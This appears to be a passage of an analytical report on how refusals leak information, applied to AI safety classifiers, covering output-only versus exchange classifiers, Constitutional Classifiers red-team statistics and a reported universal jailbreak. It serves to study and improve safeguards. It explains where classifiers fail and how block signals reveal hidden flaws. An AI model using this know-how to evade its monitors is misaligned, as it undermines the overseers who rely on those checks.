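The best-known example involves the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. A journalist, Harriet Ann Phillippi, asked the agency for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In 1976 an appeals court required the agency to justify that position publicly in as much detail as it could. American lawyers still call this kind of reply a "Glomar response".

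Probability theory shows when it works. For someone trying to decide whether a secret exists,

odds after the reply = odds before × *P*(reply | secret) / *P*(reply | no secret).

If the office gives the reply equally often whether or not there is a secret, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose instead it always gives the reply when there is a secret, but only one time in ten when there isn't. The fraction is 10, and someone who thought a secret was 10% likely now thinks it is about 53% likely.

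So the office has to refuse to answer even when a plain "no" would be harmless and convenient. The US Navy accepted this drawback for decades by neither confirming nor denying that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided to keep such weapons out of its ports, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the Americans would not say whether it was carrying any.

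### When a denial leaks data

Computer scientists have a precise version of this rule for databases that answer questions about groups of people but must not reveal facts about any one person. A program called an auditor decides whether to answer each question or deny it. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe two kinds of auditor. An *offline* auditor checks whether a finished list of questions and answers revealed anything forbidden. An *online* auditor must decide on each new question as it arrives.

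An online auditor built from the offline one would work out the true answer, check whether that answer combined with the earlier ones would reveal too much, and deny the question if so. Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2005 that this can fail because the denials themselves leak information, and they titled the journal version *Denials leak information* (2013).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all earn different salaries, and nobody may learn any one person's exact salary. An asker requests the highest of the three salaries, and the auditor answers £60,000. This is allowed because any of the three could earn that amount. The asker then requests the higher of Ana's and Ben's salaries.

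| Who earns £60,000 | True answer to the second question | Auditor that checks the true answer | Auditor that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £60,000 | Answers | Denies |
| Ben | £60,000 | Answers | Denies |
| Carla | Less than £60,000 | Denies | Denies |

If Carla is the top earner, the true answer would reveal her salary, so the first auditor refuses to answer. But an asker who knows the rule can work out that it refuses only in this case. The refusal therefore reveals that Carla earns £60,000, the fact it was meant to protect.

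The second auditor avoids the leak because it never looks at the true answer. It asks whether *any* salaries that fit the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. Here some would, so it always denies. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such an auditor *simulatable*, since the asker could have run the same procedure and predicted the denial. If *q* stands for a question and *a* for an answer, its decision about question *t* has the form

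decision = *f*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₜ; *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁),

with the new answer, *a*ₜ, left out. The asker already has everything inside the brackets, so the decision can't add anything to it.

This protection also blocks useful answers. If each of the three is equally likely to be the top earner, the second auditor refuses to answer every time, although the answer would have been harmless two times in three.

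A model that repairs ordinary bugs but stops whenever it finds a serious vulnerability resembles the first auditor, because the programmer can infer from its refusal that the file contains one. A model that declined all security repairs on a certain kind of program would resemble the second auditor, and would turn away many people whose files contained nothing dangerous.

The result doesn't carry over completely, because it assumes the asker can work out everything that follows from the information they have. Many programmers can't find the flaw in their own file, so a refusal based only on that file could still tell them something new if the system is better at finding flaws. To reveal nothing to people with limited skill and time, the decision to answer or refuse has to be one they could predict in practice.

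### A rough idea of a bug

Learning that a flaw exists can also make it worth looking for. Suppose a thorough search of a program costs $50 and finds a serious flaw half the time if there is one. If only one program in 20 has such a flaw, an attacker who searches programs at random spends an average of $2,000 per flaw found. An attacker who knows that a particular program has one expects to spend $100. In this invented example, a rumour with no technical detail could make the search 20 times cheaper.

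Most rumours also contain a little detail. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described such a case in August 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying he found the exploit with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. Madhavapeddy concluded that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

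According to Willison (2026), developers normally take a few days to discuss a fix, but Madhavapeddy saw outsiders react much faster. Within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix, a website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code.

Only the first observation concerns a rumour, because in the second the outsiders could see the patch and compare it with the old code. Neither is a controlled test. Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers, who might have got less from the same rough idea. The agents might also have found the flaw without any hint, as GPT-5.6 did in the *CyberBinGym* test for more than half of the flaws it attempted without a patch. Websites routinely receive probes for common flaws, so the ten-minute gap suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

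The report still fits what we would expect from the guessing game. A hint too vague for a person can be enough for an agent that can easily check every remaining possibility.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published large numbers of new mathematical proofs. That October, Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that OpenAI's list of 376 papers had none on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) treated this absence as some evidence, though not proof, that the companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish. Cook's reason for doubt was that proving a theorem mathematicians already believe doesn't break a code, because an attack needs a new idea.

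On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but didn't say which.

Within hours, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had tried to work it out. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods that the agency told operators to look for with those it still accepted, and inferred which ones were vulnerable. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because earlier NSA guidance had already recommended some of the choices that Valsorda took as clues. Hurst would have expected to see those choices with or without a new attack, so their fraction in the odds formula is close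 to 1. An agency that wants to avoid giving hints can therefore reuse its old wording wherever possible.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

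They did say that the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to papers on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published days earlier, and pose no immediate threat to the public. These denials were useful because people had been confusing the published papers with the secret findings. But each denial also narrows what the secret could be, which is why a strict "neither confirm nor deny" policy would have forbidden them.

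By then, other people had been guessing at the missing details for days. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, describes claims that began as "encryption is broken" and narrowed to one particular kind of attack. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, blames the lack of detail for increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that a US official told them people "don't need to hoard food".

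The privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks the secrecy has gone too far. Soghoian's main worry in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is that frightened organisations will rush to replace their cryptography, without the years of planning and testing that went into preparing computers for the year 2000, and take down important systems. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. That would calm some people, but every expert who explained why a given system was safe would also narrow the list of systems that might be vulnerable.

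The argument for announcing anything is that defenders had to act. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. Rivals learn from the announcement that a search can succeed, and the calculation about the rumour suggests that this knowledge has some value to them. But the companies would have found it hard to stay silent, because both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and outsiders would have wondered why.

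The companies also had an advantage over someone who patches a program. Moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces the old methods whether or not they are weak, so people can make the move without learning where the weakness is.

### Telling users about a block

When Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, which reveals that a classifier flagged the request as risky. What else the user can conclude depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the invented example of the safety margin, about 15% of blocks involved something harmful when the margin was narrow, and about 2% when it was wide. So the wide margin that frustrates programmers also makes each block less informative, much as the second salary auditor's needless denials hid the one that mattered.

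A company could instead switch models without telling users. That would hide the signal only as long as users couldn't tell the models apart, and it would mislead people who rely on the answer. A programmer who asks for a security check and is told the file looks fine needs to know which model checked it, because the weaker one may have missed a flaw that the stronger one would have caught. Users also can't complain about blocks they don't know about, and customer complaints were part of the reason Anthropic loosened the safeguards on Fable 5.1.

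The counterargument is that a visible block gives feedback to anyone testing the filter. A company can limit that feedback by telling the user that a switch has happened but not what in the request caused it. Honest users then know how far to trust the answer, though a programmer whose harmless request was blocked doesn't find out why.

The two companies say in their joint statement that they are strengthening their safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A safeguard that blocked only questions close to the secret weaknesses would help reveal where they are. Blocking all help with such attacks avoids this, but it also turns away students and cryptographers whose questions have nothing to do with those weaknesses.

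## Can a classifier that reads only the answer catch such harm?

An output-only classifier can catch harm that shows in the answer, but not harm that depends entirely on the request. If two exchanges have the same answer, the classifier has to treat them alike, even if only one is harmful.

### Same answer, same verdict

Let *c*(*y*) be the chance that the classifier blocks the answer *y*. For most classifiers this is 0 or 1, but it can lie in between if the classifier has some randomness built in. If a harmless exchange and a harmful exchange both contain the answer *y*, the classifier blocks each with the same chance, *c*(*y*), because it reads only *y*. This holds however the classifier works, so a larger classifier or better training data would not change the result. It also holds for any other monitor, if *y* stands for everything the monitor sees.

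A limit on accuracy follows. Let *P*(*y*, harmful) be the share of all exchanges that have the answer *y* and are harmful, and *P*(*y*, harmless) the share that have it and are harmless. On these exchanges, the classifier's expected error is

*c*(*y*) × *P*(*y*, harmless) + [1 − *c*(*y*)] × *P*(*y*, harmful).

This is a weighted average of the two shares, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Adding up over all answers gives

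lowest possible error = Σ*ᵧ* min{*P*(*y*, harmful), *P*(*y*, harmless)}.

A classifier that also reads the request has a limit of the same form, but summed over every pair of request and answer. This limit is never higher than the answer-only classifier's, because reading the request splits the exchanges that share an answer into smaller groups, and the classifier can choose the better verdict for each group. The two limits are equal if the request has no bearing on the harm.

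A classifier that reads only the answer is limited by missing information. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit, which comes from computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are cases where even a filter that reads both the request and the answer can't recognise the harmful answers in any practical amount of time.

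### Ten harmful exchanges in 10,000

Suppose a chat assistant gives 10,000 people the same short, correct function, which cuts text to 80 characters before a program stores it. In 9,990 of the exchanges, the user asked for the function from scratch or pasted in a draft that nobody else uses. In the other ten, the user pasted in the version that a popular program still runs. That version doesn't cut the text, and comparing it with the answer exposes a vulnerability.

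| Classifier's rule for this answer | Harmful exchanges stopped | Harmless exchanges blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it every time | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block it half the time, at random | 5 on average | 4,995 on average | 5,000 |
| Block it every time | 10 | 9,990 | 9,990 |

The lowest possible error is 10 in 10,000. A classifier that achieves it is right 99.9% of the time but stops none of the harm, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Any rule that stops some of the harmful exchanges also blocks 999 harmless ones for each harmful one it stops. Such a rule is worth using only if missing a harmful exchange is more than 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That might be true for a weapon, but for everyday code, blocking would mean refusing to write the function at all.

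The problem remains even though long answers rarely repeat word for word, because the probabilities in the formula cover every request that could have led to the answer, not only the one that did. A corrected calendar program could have come from an old version with the fault on any line, or from a request to write the whole program. The classifier can still use general knowledge. A file from a bank's payment system is more likely than a school calendar to have contained a serious vulnerability, so a cautious company could block more of the bank files. But among the bank files, the classifier couldn't distinguish a dangerous repair from a change of font.

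### Information that appears only with the request

Information theory has a measure for this. Let *S* be a secret, *X* the request and *Y* the answer, and let *H* again be the remaining uncertainty in bits. The answer alone provides

*I*(*S*; *Y*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *Y*)

bits about the secret. To somebody who already has the request, it provides

*I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) = *H*(*S* | *X*) − *H*(*S* | *X*, *Y*).

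*I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) can be much larger than *I*(*S*; *Y*). Suppose *S* is the last digit of a padlock code, with all ten digits equally likely. A user sends a random digit *X*, and the model replies with *Y*, the last digit of *X* + *S*. If the user sent 7 and the reply is 2, *S* must be 5. Someone who sees only the 2 learns nothing about *S*, because each value of *S* would produce a 2 for exactly one of the ten equally likely requests. So *I*(*S*; *Y*) is 0, while *I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The repaired calendar file works the same way, with about 10 bits instead of 3.3.

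A classifier turns the answer, *Y*, into a score. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation on *Y* can produce more information about *S* than *Y* contains. So if the answer alone contains no information about *S*, the score doesn't either.

A classifier that reads only the answer can produce false positives as well as miss harm. Suppose the user already knows the padlock digit, writes it in a note and asks the model to translate the note into French. The translation contains the digit, so *I*(*S*; *Y*) is 3.3 bits, but *I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) is 0 because the user learns nothing new about it. If the classifier blocks the translation to protect the digit, it withholds information the user already had. It could make the same mistake when a scientist asks a model to tidy the grammar of a sensitive procedure.

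### Where the answer is enough

Many helpful answers describe the problem they solve. Suppose that in six of the ten harmful exchanges above, the model had added a sentence naming the missing check and the program it came from. Those six answers would no longer match the harmless ones, so the classifier could block them, and the lowest possible number of errors would fall from ten to four.

Other content is dangerous whatever the user asked. Complete instructions for a chemical weapon are as harmful in reply to a question about gardening as in reply to a direct request. For such content, the answer is often better evidence than the request because it shows what information the user received.

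For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 requests to seven models with downloadable weights and collected 41,944 exchanges. More than half of the requests were labelled "malicious" in their source collections, but only 3.66% of the exchanges ended in a harmful answer. Only 509 requests drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. The request alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether the answer will be harmful, mostly because models often answer malicious requests safely.

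The team then trained five classifiers on whole exchanges and tested them with and without the answer. They scored each classifier on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.04. The best classifier's score rose from 0.052 with the request alone to 0.885 with both. That jump overstates how much the answer helps, because this classifier had never learned to work without one. The other four scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with the request alone and between 0.65 and 0.71 with both. After the first 30% of the answer, the classifiers had reached about 85–95% of their final scores.

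Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier that reads only the answer would do well on this material, though they did not test one. Much of the task was to tell whether the model had complied with a malicious request, and a refusal is usually easy to recognise without seeing the request. Harmful repairs are different because the model is helpful in both the harmless and the harmful case, and the user may not have shown any malicious intent.

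### Why no useful release is safe for every reader

Statisticians faced a version of this problem with databases. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that a useful database can't meet this standard in general, because readers may combine its contents with other things they know.

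Dwork gives an example in which people's exact heights are secret. A database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark reveals little by itself, and the published average doesn't mention Gross. Together they give her exact height, even if she isn't in the database. The remark corresponds to the request and the average to the answer.

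The general proof resembles the padlock example. A useful release must contain something its readers could not have predicted. Someone who knows the data can turn this unpredictable part into a string of random digits, add the secret to them and give the result to a reader as a tip. The tip is useless alone, but a reader who also has the release can work out the same digits and subtract them to recover the secret.

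The proof also gives a number. Compare a reader who has both the tip and the release with one who has only the tip. The first reader's chance of learning the secret exceeds the second's by at least

1 − (*γ* + *μ* + *ε*).

Here *γ* is the chance that the database holds no secret of the right length, *μ* is the best chance of finding one without a tip, and *ε* measures how far the digits are from perfectly random. If all three are 0.01, the gap is at least 97 percentage points.

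A database that returned nothing, or only noise, would be safe, so Dwork and Naor (2010) conclude in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". They also warn against overinterpreting the proof, which constructs one, arguably contrived, adversary for each database. The proof rules out a guarantee against all possible outside knowledge, but it doesn't show that most releases are dangerous.

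Encryption can meet a standard much like the one Dalenius wanted, because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. A database has no such key, since the honest analyst and the snoop receive the same output. A chat assistant has a similar problem, because the user who needs the repair can also be the one who might misuse it.

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, replaces the absolute guarantee with a relative one. Any disclosure should be almost as likely whether or not a person's data is in the database. Systems usually achieve this by adding a little random noise to their answers. An average is still useful with a little noise, but this method won't work for code because a slightly inaccurate repair may not run at all.

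AI companies also have an advantage over the keeper of a database, who can't know what readers have heard elsewhere. A company running a model has the user's request, but an output-only classifier doesn't use it. The request won't include everything the user knows, but it often contains the old file or failed procedure that the user needs to compare with the answer.

### Leakage and its price

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, carry this reasoning over to language models. They judge an answer by what it lets someone conclude, and not by whether its text is forbidden. Take a question whose answer a person shouldn't learn. Let *p* be how strongly the person believes the correct answer beforehand, and *p*′ how strongly they believe it afterwards. The leakage is

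*p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*).

If belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.03 bits, because the formula multiplies by the final belief, *p*′. It includes this factor because someone who is still 99% sure of the wrong answers has gained little they could act on.

By this definition, a system is safe if its average leakage stays below a limit, *ε*, for the worst possible request and every starting belief in a chosen set. The limit applies to a single exchange, so leakage over *k* exchanges can reach *kε*, or more if the answers depend on one another.

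The simplest way to respect the limit is to answer at random. If the worst request could leak *L* bits, the system gives its real answer with probability

*t* = min(*ε* / *L*, 1)

and otherwise returns nothing. The honest user's benefit shrinks by the same factor. With *L* at 2.85 bits and *ε* at 0.285, the system answers one request in ten. To keep the total below 0.285 bits over ten independent exchanges, it would have to answer only one in 100.

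A more selective system can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how useful any such system can be. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three terms: the leakage limit *ε*, an amount that depends on how far their question differs from the forbidden one, and whatever the answer teaches about permitted conclusions. A system can therefore be both safe and useful when honest and malicious users want to know different things. When the task is a repair, they may want to know the same thing. The owner of a faulty program and an attacker with a copy of it both want to find the fault, so the second term is zero, and a limit tight enough to hide the fault from the attacker also hides it from the owner.

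Under this definition, leakage depends on what the person believed before the answer arrived, and an output-only classifier doesn't have that information. To prevent leakage whatever the person's prior beliefs, it would have to treat each working file as if it might go to someone who holds a vulnerable older version. It would then block nearly all working files, much as the salary auditor that never looked at the true answer had to refuse every time.

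The definition is seriously limited as a practical rule because nobody can list the beliefs of every possible attacker, which calculating the worst case would require. It is more useful for stating what a safeguard should limit than for building one.

### The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

Anthropic had good practical reasons to judge answers alone when it built its first Constitutional Classifiers. One was that answers are much shorter than requests, so they take less compute to classify. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from its Claude.ai chat service, requests averaged 19,323 tokens and answers averaged 607, so a classifier that reads only answers processes about 3% as much text as one that reads only requests.

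Speed also mattered. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act too late. Anthropic trained its output-only classifier to predict at every token whether the full answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as that prediction crossed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the answer too late to keep the harmful content from the user in only 1.17% of cases.

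Answers are also harder for an attacker to disguise than requests, at least when the attacker wants complete instructions, because the request can take countless forms but the answer usually has to contain the instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the output-only classifier did better on jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind than on familiar ones. The paper's explanation is that the unfamiliar part was in the requests, which this classifier did not read, and that some of these jailbreaks made the model's answers look odd.

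The system as a whole did well in tests. With prizes of up to $15,000 on offer, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions in detail, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product.

An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary conversations than the unguarded model, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. It cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In the public challenge of February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, four of them got answers to all eight, and the company judged one participant's method universal.

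In a sample of attempts from the prototype's tests, 14% succeeded against the model's training alone, 2% succeeded once Anthropic added an input classifier, and 0.5% succeeded with both that and the output-only classifier. The output-only classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attempts that got past the input classifier. The 14% figure was low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them through, so these percentages don't indicate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

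None of these tests shows how the classifiers would handle a repair or a correction. The forbidden questions were direct requests for hazardous information, and an automatic grader scored each answer largely by how many expected facts and phrases it contained. An answer that corrected one number in a failing procedure would have scored close to zero, however much it helped. The test would have missed the same harm as the output-only classifier, because both checked for dangerous content in the answer's text.

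The designers knew that some answers make no sense without the request. They trained the input classifier to block requests that tried to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unreadable on its own. A request to repair a file does neither, so this precaution wouldn't apply. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier.

### OpenAI's safe completions

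In *safe completions*, a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, graders see both the request and the final answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) calls the method "output-centric", a term that describes what the training judges rather than what the graders read.

OpenAI's earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to the intent that a request suggested, which made them sensitive to wording. The o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, then refused when the same question sounded more suspicious. The new method rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. One grader gives each answer a safety score, *s*, and another gives it a helpfulness score, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

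*r* = *h* × *s*.

The test in the rules is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and troubleshooting is listed among the kinds of help to consider. In principle that covers corrections, and a grader that reads the failed procedure in the request might notice that a single number in the answer fixes it. The request also matters because the model should refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

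Suppose a repaired file scores 1 for helpfulness, while general advice on secure programming scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Training will favour the repaired file unless its safety score falls below 0.5. A grader would have grounds to score it that low only if it saw the original file in the request as well as the repaired one, and noticed that comparing them exposed a serious vulnerability.

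OpenAI reports good results from the method overall. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to risky biology questions, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so these gaps can't be attributed to the training method alone. In a fairer comparison, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On the biology questions, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

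Yuan and colleagues sort their results by the user's apparent intent and the type of harm, but not by whether an answer is dangerous in itself or only when read with the request. The gains may therefore not extend to answers of the second kind. The method mainly works by giving less detail, which works best when the danger is in the detail. For the baker whose water was too hot, "use cooler water" is vaguer than "use water at 35 °C", but it still identifies the mistake.

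## What changes when the classifier also reads the request?

A classifier that reads both the request and the answer has the old file as well as the new one, so it could in principle detect what comparing them reveals. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got past this kind of classifier less often, though the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it look. The tests did not measure whether the classifier detects the harm in a repair or a correction. Other experiments show that the request can also mislead a classifier.

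### How an exchange classifier works

Let *x* be the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, … the successive batches of the answer. After batch *k*, an output-only classifier's score depends only on *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ. The exchange classifier's score also depends on the request:

*s*ₖ = *g*(*x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ).

The system stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. The classifier processes the request once and stores the result, so checking each new batch takes little compute.

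In the calendar example, the classifier has already read the old line 612 when it reaches line 612 of the new file. It still has to spot the one line that differs and work out whether the difference matters. Cunningham and colleagues, who wanted to catch disguised answers, trained it on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nothing they describe would have taught it to compare two versions of a file.

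Checking a repair while the model writes it can also reveal where the fault is. Suppose the classifier checks ten lines at a time and stops the answer at the batch containing line 612. A user who sees where the answer stopped, and guesses why, has narrowed the fault from 1,000 lines to ten. This reveals log₂ 100, or about 6.6, of the 10 bits in the complete answer. The system could avoid this by withholding the whole answer until the check is finished, but every user would then wait longer.

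### The red-team comparison

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. The attackers looked for a single way of prompting that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" in the safeguard if it worked on more than five of the eight. It worked on a question if the answer had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

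The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so that neither could do better just by refusing more.

| | Separate input and output-only classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
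| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours' work on average | 1, after 100 hours' work |
| Computing cost | 100% | 150% |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The rates in the table support that, but the new system's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. The 95% confidence interval for that count is about 0.24 to 7.2, or 1.1 to 32 per million queries. The old system's rate of 18.7 is well inside that range. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

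Even that calculation understates the uncertainty, because it treats the queries as independent when one attacker may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that the strength of the classifier mostly determines the strength of the whole system. The difference in classifier size is a more serious complication. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output-only classifier was a smaller model. The new classifier was therefore more capable as well as able to see the request. Its larger size also accounts for the 50% higher cost. Separating the two effects would have required testing an output-only classifier of the same size.

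Two later, cheaper systems that also read both the request and the answer had rates as low or lower, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But by then the researchers had also changed the classifiers, some of the questions and the payments. Paid attackers can also miss weaknesses. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

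Reading both the request and the answer probably helps against people who want complete instructions for a weapon. The comparison provides almost no evidence about repairs and corrections, because the grading again rewarded detail, which a one-number correction doesn't have.

### What the answer adds to the request

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers, and all of them scored higher when given both the request and the answer than when given the request alone. The best score was 0.885 out of 1. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier blocks.

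The test set had 6,998 exchanges, about 249 of them harmful. The table shows the approximate number of exchanges blocked, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Request only: harmful blocked | Request only: harmless blocked | Both sides: harmful blocked | Both sides: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 152 | 175 | 188 | 104 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 166 | 196 | 187 | 118 |
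| Llama Guard 3 | 212 | 2,800 | 218 | 73 |
| WildGuard | 147 | 153 | 189 | 139 |
| LAYA | 153 | 167 | 178 | 117 |

All five classifiers blocked more harmful exchanges and fewer harmless ones when they had the answer. With only the request, Llama Guard 3 blocked more than 40% of all exchanges. The request-only results put the classifiers at a disadvantage, though, because they had all trained on complete exchanges.

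Adding the answer helped much less before this training. With the answer, WildGuard's score rose from 0.041 to 0.615 and Llama Guard 3's from 0.037 to 0.252, but the other three classifiers gained little. WildGuard and Llama Guard were built to judge answers as well as requests. More text therefore isn't enough if a classifier hasn't been trained to use it, which is a reason to doubt that a general-purpose exchange classifier would notice a dangerous repair.

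The labels limit what the study can show about repairs. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled every exchange by whether the answer complied with a malicious intent. By that rule, an answer to "fix this code" is harmless unless the request shows malice, whatever the repaired file reveals. Even for plainly malicious requests, people disagreed about which answers were harmful. When two people checked 1,050 exchanges, one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

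*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports a similar gap in severity between requests and answers. In 1,250 exchanges with two commercial models, the answer was mostly less severe than the request, but in a small share it was more severe. Sometimes the model had added harmful material that the user had not asked for, which a classifier that read only the request could not have detected. The paper leaves for future work a controlled comparison between filters that read the answer and filters that do not.

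### What the request adds to the answer

Unlike an output-only classifier, an exchange classifier also reads the request, so the more relevant experiment would start with the answer and add the request, which Mishra and colleagues did not do.

Their request-only scores may also overstate how informative requests are. Some of their sources contained only malicious requests and others only benign ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising the type of request. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, controlled for this by using requests that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. The request alone predicted safety little better than chance on these, even when it had predicted well on the full collections they came from. One simple method that used only the answers picked the safe one in 73.1% of 1,743 pairs.

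Kadadekar tested simple text-similarity measures, not purpose-built classifiers. And a request that is useless alone can still be essential when read with the answer, as in the padlock example.

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) ran the more relevant experiment on Llama Guard 3 in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. Their collection contains 21,640 human-checked requests and answers in English and seven South-East Asian languages. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers once with the request and once without it.

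When a harmful request received a harmless answer, the classifier wrongly judged both harmful in 4% of cases when it read the answer with the request, and in 1% when it read the answer without it. When both were harmful, it recognised the harmful request but judged the answer harmless in 16% of cases with the request and 26% without it. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the classifier was taking a shortcut, judging some answers harmful because of the request rather than their content.

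The shortcut had benefits as well as drawbacks. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce 70 harmful answers and 930 harmless ones, roughly the proportion that Mishra and colleagues found. At the error rates above, hiding the request from the classifier would let through about seven more harmful answers but wrongly block about 28 fewer harmless ones. Most people would show the classifier the request and accept the extra wrongly blocked answers when the subject is weapons, but they might not for everyday questions.

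The result also doesn't show that the request helped the classifier interpret the answer. A classifier that flagged more answers after any harmful request would produce the same pattern of more false alarms and fewer misses. Lowering the threshold of a classifier that had never seen the request could have a similar effect. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both versions raised equally many false alarms, and then count the misses.

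The exchanges most relevant to repair have a harmless request and a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3 misjudged more than 99% of these, often by calling both the request and the answer harmless. Its verdicts after harmless requests were much the same whether or not it was given the request, so the mistakes seem to come from a failure to recognise the harm in the answer rather than from the request's innocent wording.

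That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Tasawong and colleagues used a third label, "sensitive", when their reviewers had no clear majority. They treated sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful, so an exchange that was borderline on both sides counted as a safe request with a harmful answer. Still, a classifier with this weakness would be poorly suited to spotting a dangerous repair, where the request is usually innocent.

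### When harmless text changes the verdict

Requests are often much longer than answers. A programmer who asks for one repair may paste in thousands of lines unrelated to the flaw, and an exchange classifier has to read them all.

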